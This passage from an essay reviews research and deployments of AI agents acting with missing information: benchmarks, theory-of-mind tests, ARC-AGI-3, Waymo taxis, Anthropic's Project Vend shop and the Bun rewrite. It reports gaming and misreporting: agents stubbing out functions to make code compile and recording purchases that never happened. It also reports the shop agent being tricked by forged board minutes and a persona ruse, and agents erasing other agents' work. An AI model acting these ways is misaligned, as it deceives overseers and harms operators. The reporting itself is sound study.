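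Readers can tell that they are missing the meaning of a made-up word, but they have no such warning when a familiar word has been redefined. One contract in the tests requires a distributor to report misuse of the "Trademarks", which another part of the contract defines as the names in a particular list. A reader who sees only the first clause has no reason to suspect that it excludes similar names outside the list.

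Extra reasoning does not replace such a definition. Wu and Xiao asked another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to write its own explanation of each term before answering. This corrected 86 errors but introduced 79 new ones, so accuracy rose only from 70% to 71%. Giving the model the real definition raised accuracy to 97%. Repeating the question did not help much either, since 93 of the model's 229 initial errors recurred in all ten further attempts. The model's stated confidence did not indicate which of its answers about redefined words were wrong.

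Models drafted the answer keys for these tests, and some keys are doubtful. Two checking models both accepted the key for 18 of 20 questions about the invented vocabularies, but for only 13 of 20 questions about contracts.

Models fill gaps partly out of habit, which an instruction can change. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a pilot test in which models answered questions that their reference material covered only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence telling it to stay within the material cut this to zero. The same sentence cut the rate for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 90% to 6%, but that model then also withheld 7% of the answers it could have given. The instruction works when a model can compare the question with its material, so it would do less for the distributor's contract, where the clause looks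 complete.

### Whether agents ask

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Models asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. Models usually don't state their assumptions either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that left out something essential, such as what the question referred to. Of these answers, 52% were wrong, and only 27 began by stating an assumption or pointing out the gap.

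A guess can do more damage when the model is also acting. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with four harnesses on 48 computer tasks. A *harness* is the software that gives a model its instructions and carries out its commands. Every task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each combination of model and harness attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

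| What the instructions omit | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as which files are off limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is partly a product of the design, because an agent can obey an unstated rule only by guessing it or asking. The result is still worrying because agents that weren't told the constraints finished as often as usual, so a user who saw only the finished work might not learn that they had broken a rule. A user would notice the failure of agents without a goal, which mostly left the work unfinished.

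Because nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by assuming that an agent that asked would do as well as it had on the complete task. On that assumption, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents seldom asked about constraints. The harness also affected how often agents asked. With NullClaw, the five models asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three harnesses.

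*LHAW* (2026) gave agents a tool for questioning the user and tested them on software repairs with details removed. The tool raised the share of repairs that GPT-5.2 solved in at least one of three attempts from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% with or without the tool. Agents may sometimes be able to recover the missing details from the code instead of asking.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that in simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, they were on average 43% and 50% of the way through their actions, by which point a wrong assumption could have affected much of the work.

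Newer models still rarely ask questions, and they often ask about the wrong thing. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents use a computer on behalf of simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all tasks, the models asked 609 questions. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

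*Asking but Missing* (2026) studies 12 models that write programs to answer questions about data. A model may ask how to break ties or handle missing values, receive correct answers, and still write a program whose result depends on another choice it never asked about. This is the same difficulty as with Savage's small worlds, since an agent can ask only about decisions it has recognised as open.

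Some agents recognise that they are missing information and act anyway. When *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with meaningless text, some agents wrote that they lacked the information and then chose an action, although they could have asked. A baseline agent in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) correctly identified what was blocking 54 of 64 tasks, but met the strict standard for responding to it in only 26. Training a model to detect missing facts may therefore not be enough to make it act more cautiously.

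### Acting on what someone else believes

Tests of theory of mind show a similar gap between judging and acting. In a standard test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a child can predict that Sally will look in the basket by using the simple rule that people look for things where they last saw them. This prediction seems to show that the child understands Sally's false belief, but the rule doesn't require attributing any belief to her.

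The hospital robot has to make a correct prediction and also stop the nurse from fetching a second dose. *Planning theory of mind* is the ability to plan such interventions using an understanding of how beliefs cause behaviour.

*SimpleToM* (Yuling Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can predict a character's behaviour from what the character believes. In one story, a shopper carries a tin of crisps to the till without knowing that the crisps are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always recognised what a character did not know, but it predicted the character's behaviour correctly only about half the time.

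Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) went further in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* by requiring an intervention. A persuader had to get a simple program to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The program had only some of the facts and its own preferences, so the persuader had to find out which facts it had and what it preferred, then reveal the right facts. People succeeded 11 percentage points more often than o1-preview. When the experimenters supplied this information at the start, o1-preview did better than people. It could plan the persuasion but was worse than people at finding the information the plan required, which is also where models failed in QuestBench.

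*Doing Things with Words* (2025) tested agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model. The agents had to respond to a speaker's sentence with the action that fitted what the speaker knew. They could not use the relevant beliefs reliably even when the experimenters listed them, and they did no better with simple beliefs than with beliefs about beliefs. Because the experimenters supplied the beliefs, more computing power for inferring them would not have fixed the failure.

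Conversely, a high success rate at persuasion does not show that a model worked out what each listener was thinking. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* indicates that a model may change people's minds without doing this. A fluent general argument can persuade many people regardless of what they believed before.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview date from 2024, and current models may do better. The experiments involve one other person or program at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent could keep track of a nurse, a porter and a doctor who hold different beliefs about one another.

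### Games with hidden rules

An agent in a new environment may lack far more than one fact. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) created 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on any cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules, including what the keys do and how to win.

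A game that allowed all of these actions would offer 4,102 choices at each turn and about 10³⁶ sequences of ten actions. Random play is impractical beyond the introductory levels because the designers rejected any later level that a million random moves could complete.

People can solve every game, in the sense that at least two of ten members of the public completed all its levels on their first encounter, and for many games six or more did. This does not mean that each person could solve every game.

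The score rewards a player for needing few actions. Apart from a small bonus for beating the human baseline, the score for a completed level is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that a fairly efficient human player needed and a is the number that the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the testers stop an agent after five times the human median. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries 1/15 of the weight and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the human baseline on levels one to three, takes twice as many actions on level four and fails level five therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

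At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The foundation's report *Claude Opus 5* gives that model a score of 30.16% in July, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model has available as it works. The 37-point gain came from a better way of keeping track of what had happened.

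An agent would score 62.7% if it completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline. It could also get that score by playing more efficiently but failing some of the harder levels, so the score is not the percentage of games won.

The rapid rise may partly reflect preparation for this kind of game. The foundation keeps the scored games private and makes them unlike the public ones, but it suspects that developers' training data covered its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the colour numbering from those tests even though it wasn't in the prompt. Harnesses can also contain human knowledge. A harness that researchers built by hand raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game but left it at 0% on another.

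GPT-6 Astra's results are still strong evidence that an agent can learn unfamiliar rules without exhaustive search. Trying every sequence in the game would have ruined its score, and no computer could list 10³⁶ sequences. The score does not measure how much the agent computed between moves, because the foundation counts only actions that affect the game. An agent could simulate a million futures before pressing a key without lowering its score.

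The designers also made the games much less open than a hospital. They fixed a short list of actions, and nothing in a game changes until the player acts. Each game has a definite goal, which the player has to discover, and the game shows when the player has reached it. The hospital robot could explore its ward for years without a signal that it had correctly balanced one patient's comfort against another's safety.

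### Finishing long tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 computer tasks that resemble ordinary work more closely. A typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expenses claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking a simulated user.

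Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and the agent gets partial credit for those it passes. The benchmark reports a partial score, which is the average of all the task scores, and a full score, which is the share of tasks with a perfect score (*RSIAgent*, 2026). An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full score of zero.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. Success rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes. These results are from June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were released, so they may understate what current agents can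 do.

The agents could usually operate the software. They more often failed because they forgot a constraint, missed a message that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked. They were weakest when they had to infer something the instructions did not state and keep it up to date. These conditions turn an MDP into a POMDP, but the failures do not prove that computational complexity was the cause.

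XLANG Lab also checked some tasks for side effects. One agent noticed that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk. Like R1 with the bomb, it failed to use a relevant fact it already had. Another agent uploaded a project successfully but exposed a password-like key in one of its files. An agent can therefore complete the scored task while causing harm that the score doesn't measure. XLANG Lab caught these cases because it had written separate checks for them, but nobody can write a check for every side effect in an open environment.

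### Thinking for longer

If agents fail because they overlook consequences, giving them more time to think might help. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron et al., 2025) examined 4,018 records of agents repairing software and scored each for overthinking, which means reasoning at length when the agent could have tried something and observed the result. Agents with higher scores fixed fewer faults, and models trained to reason at length scored nearly three times as high as other models. But a difficult fault can make an agent both reason longer and fail, so this correlation does not show that overthinking caused the failures.

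In the same study, running a model twice with low reasoning effort and keeping the attempt with less overthinking fixed 27.3% of the faults for $800. This cost 43% less than running it with high effort, which fixed only slightly more. Longer thinking was therefore poor value in this test, though not harmful.

The results of *OSWorld 2.0* also suggest diminishing returns. GPT-5.5 reached a completion rate of about 14% with 37,000 output tokens per task, or roughly 2,600 tokens per percentage point. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reached about 18% and 21%, and each point beyond GPT-5.5's rate took 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking. Raising GPT-5.5's limit from 150 steps to 500 made almost no difference.

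How agents use computation may matter more than how much they use. In every model that XLANG Lab analysed, error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of activity. By Russell and Wefald's standard, checking a long task for errors would often be worth the computation.

Agents also continue after further work has become pointless. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested coding agents on repairs with deliberate obstacles, in 19,371 runs across eight model configurations. Where an obstacle required outside help, the agents gathered enough evidence to establish this in 98.6% of runs, yet in 33.5% they kept going until they had used up their budget. A tool that let agents hand the problem to a person, and told them that not finishing was acceptable, reduced the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

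Stopping too soon can be just as common. The agents in *BABA-Bench* (2026) act on behalf of simulated patients and can take up to 150 actions per case. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained, and only 219 reached the limit. A higher limit would not have helped in most of these runs. Two of the models could usually carry out a safe plan when given one, so their main difficulty was finding one.

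## Observations of deployed systems

An experimenter who removes a fact from a task knows what the agent should notice. Deployed systems have to deal with whatever happens in a city or an office, and no one knows in advance what they should notice. Driverless taxis, a shop run by a language model and a large software project show how well agents cope without exhaustive search, and which of the four demands give them trouble. Because none of them used exhaustive search, they can't show how large a problem has to be before such a search becomes impractical.

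### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis. To cross a junction, a car has to predict what pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will do. *MultiPath* (2019), by Yuning Chai and colleagues at Waymo, describes a neural network that starts with a fixed list of typical paths, such as going straight on or turning left. For each road user, the network gives every path a probability and adjusts the path to fit the scene. Waymo later set outside researchers a similar problem, in which their programs had one second of recorded movement from which to forecast up to six possible paths for each of up to eight road users over the next eight seconds.

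If a program considers six possible paths for each of eight road users, it has 48 forecasts to make when it treats them separately, but 6⁸ = 1,679,616 combinations to consider when it treats them together. Separate forecasts avoid nearly all of that computation, though they may predict that two drivers will take the same gap. Looking only eight seconds ahead saves even more. The horizon can be this short because a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 107 metres in that time, several times its stopping distance, and can make a new forecast long before the eight seconds are up.

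A network trained on recordings of how people usually move doesn't have to infer what a cyclist believes. Waymo's taxis may use different software from that described in its published research. A car that is uncertain how to proceed can send a "confirmation check" to a remote human operator (Hoodline, 2025).

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

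| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

At the human rate, about 58 crashes would have caused a serious injury or a death over that distance. Waymo's cars had about three.

The figures for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The comparison group is everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures don't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. They also don't adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is riskier. Because many people never report minor crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human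 injury rate, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to the serious-injury figures.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, although Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin. Police-reportable crashes include many that injure nobody, so this percentage doesn't measure the same thing as Waymo's.

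Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. These counts include crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The map lists lanes, crossings and traffic lights in advance, so the cars' environment is less open than it appears. The map can't list changes that affect the whole city at once.

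### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

Waymo designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and returned them to its depots in waves.

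Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a hypothetical example shows how suddenly a queue can form. Ten operators who each answer two requests a minute can handle 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive every minute, almost every car gets a prompt answer. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 requests are waiting and the next car will wait ten minutes for its answer.

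If a car's software assumes the usual wait of a few seconds, it will badly underestimate the disruption caused by requesting confirmation when the wait is ten minutes and the car is blocking a junction. The estimate will also omit the delay that the request causes for every car behind it in the queue. Requesting confirmation can therefore be a bad policy for a fleet even when it is the right choice for a single car. Waymo had adopted the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

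The requests also had a common cause. When traffic lights fail across a city, every car near one is unsure what to do for the same reason, so one answer could serve them all. In response, Waymo began giving its whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that each car could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This should help in the next power cut, but less so in an emergency for which Waymo has not prepared similar information.

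Even a prompt answer might not have freed every car, because some of the stopped taxis were blocking one another. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. A program that predicts only a few seconds ahead also could not predict the jam. Stopping is usually the safest thing an uncertain car can do over the next eight seconds, but it causes harm when many cars stay stopped for much longer.

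### A shop run by a language model

The taxis had trouble getting an answer in time, but a language model running a shop often didn't look for one. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the project Project Vend and the agent Claudius. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, kept notes and talked to customers through Slack, an office messaging service. It could also search the web, ask people to refill the fridge, and write to wholesalers, who were secretly played by Andon Labs.

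Claudius lost money, most of all on tungsten cubes and other metal novelties, which staff had started ordering after one of them asked for a cube as a joke. It quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, then bought many and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sell for $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

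Customers also talked Claudius into giving discounts and sometimes free items. Anthropic's employees got 25% off, although they made up about 99% of the customers. A discount that large can wipe out a shop's profit. For example, a can that costs the shop $2.40 and is priced at $3 would sell for $2.25. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

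Claudius made these mistakes because it did not detect that it lacked the cubes' cost. With that number, working out that a cube sells at a loss takes one subtraction, so neither long horizons nor a vast number of plans caused the failure. Language models had the same weakness in the experiments with missing facts, but here Claudius could have found the missing fact with one web search.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, compare prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check the price and delivery time before quoting for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic counted the required check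 among the changes that helped most. A compulsory check means the agent no longer has to judge whether it knows enough, although it will make a few checks it didn't need.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

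Several of these changes overlapped, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. The customers' behavior had also changed, because Anthropic's staff were getting tired of haggling.

Routine checks did not cover some dangers. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law forbids this. A search would have found the law, but nothing prompted the agents to look for one.

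### Customers who lie

The *Wall Street Journal* tested both versions of Claudius in its newsroom in late 2025. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, wrote an account that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The first version followed its rules while only a few of her colleagues were talking to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined in. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

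The second version used the newer model, with Seymour Cash as its supervisor, and refused such requests for a while. Then a reporter produced a forged company document and the minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to these, the board had suspended Cash's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after some discussion, and everything was free again.

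Claudius had no sensor that could test the story, just as Briggs's robot had none when its operator claimed to own the red tower. Claudius could have asked the people who set up the shop, but only after recognizing that the documents might be false. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another possible explanation, that the long message history had made the agent lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also noted that this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the public one.

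The newsroom's results are consistent with Anthropic's report of a more successful second phase. Nearly all the newsroom's customers were trying to trick the agent, and an agent that fails with such customers can still deal competently with honest ones.

A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, handled forgery better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked it to obtain supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that told it to treat a request as official. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it. It lost track of some orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference, though the supplies arrived just in time.

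Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that he doubted people could run the original vending machine much better. He also said that the agents do worse as a business becomes more complicated. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, had $100,000 to spend and a three-year lease. It hired staff, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

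### A program translated in 11 days

A programmer can often find out in seconds that a decision was bad, which may take a shopkeeper weeks. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the job covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days. He was the only engineer supervising about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He thought that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

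Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two reviewed it for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the translator's reasoning, and they had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. They ran on the same model as the translator, just as Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, but they had a narrower job than Cash and could compare the new code with the old.

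The agents then used two automatic sources of feedback, first the Rust compiler and then Bun's own tests. The compiler, which turns Rust code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them. The tests are in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they work whichever language Bun itself is written in. They make 1,386,826 separate checks on one version of Linux. The agents cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner adopted the new code once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports, and he reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any tests.

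The existing tests made this close to a tightly bounded task. Sumner could list the files, the checks and the end point before he started. An agent could check the old program to see what the new one should do, so it rarely needed to ask anybody. Nobody was trying to deceive it. A failed attempt would have wasted time and money, but Sumner could have discarded it without affecting Bun's users. By contrast, an agent writing an entirely new program has no old version to copy, and someone has to decide what the program is for.

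The agents' effects on one another were less bounded. About two minutes into the full run, several agents that shared a copy of the code issued commands that set aside or erased changes other agents hadn't yet saved. Sumner banned the commands and divided the agents among four copies, rather than trying to make them predict one another. Other agents, told to make the code compile, replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which removed the errors without fixing the functions. Sumner again changed the instructions, and told the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify it.

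The translation passed every test, but Sumner lists 19 known faults that it introduced, all of which he says his team has fixed. In one case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048. This reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Even a million checks can cover only a small fraction of a program's possible inputs, since a single function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, of them.

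Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed" when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to the new version in June. Willison (2026), an independent developer, searched his copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public. This supports the claim that Anthropic had put the translated program into use, but it doesn't show how long the work took or how many faults remain.

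### What operators' reports leave out

Of these three cases, only the taxis have a comparison group. Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager alongside Claudius, and no team translated Bun by hand, so the year of work that the agents saved is Sumner's guess. The *Wall Street Journal* tested two versions of Claudius, but one after the other, so the reporters had a week's practice at deceiving the first before they tested the second.

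Operators also choose much of what they publish. Waymo has less choice than the others because a federal order requires it to report crashes, including minor ones. Anthropic chose what to reveal about its shop. It was open about the losses and embarrassments, but these cost little money and were rather funny, and a company may be less open about a failure that hurts its customers.

Operators never learn about some of their systems' effects. Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something touches the Waymo vehicle, so it excludes a crash in which a stalled taxi forces another driver to swerve into a third car. This is fair to both sides, because police records also omit human drivers whose cars made no contact, but neither figure measures this kind of harm. Nor does either figure count a patient's missed appointment caused by the gridlock in San Francisco.

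A record with no disasters is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones, even when the operator records everything. If each of the hospital robot's deliveries carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, the robot has about a 90% chance of making 10,000 deliveries without one. The hospital would need about 300,000 deliveries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, and someone would still have to trace it back to the robot.
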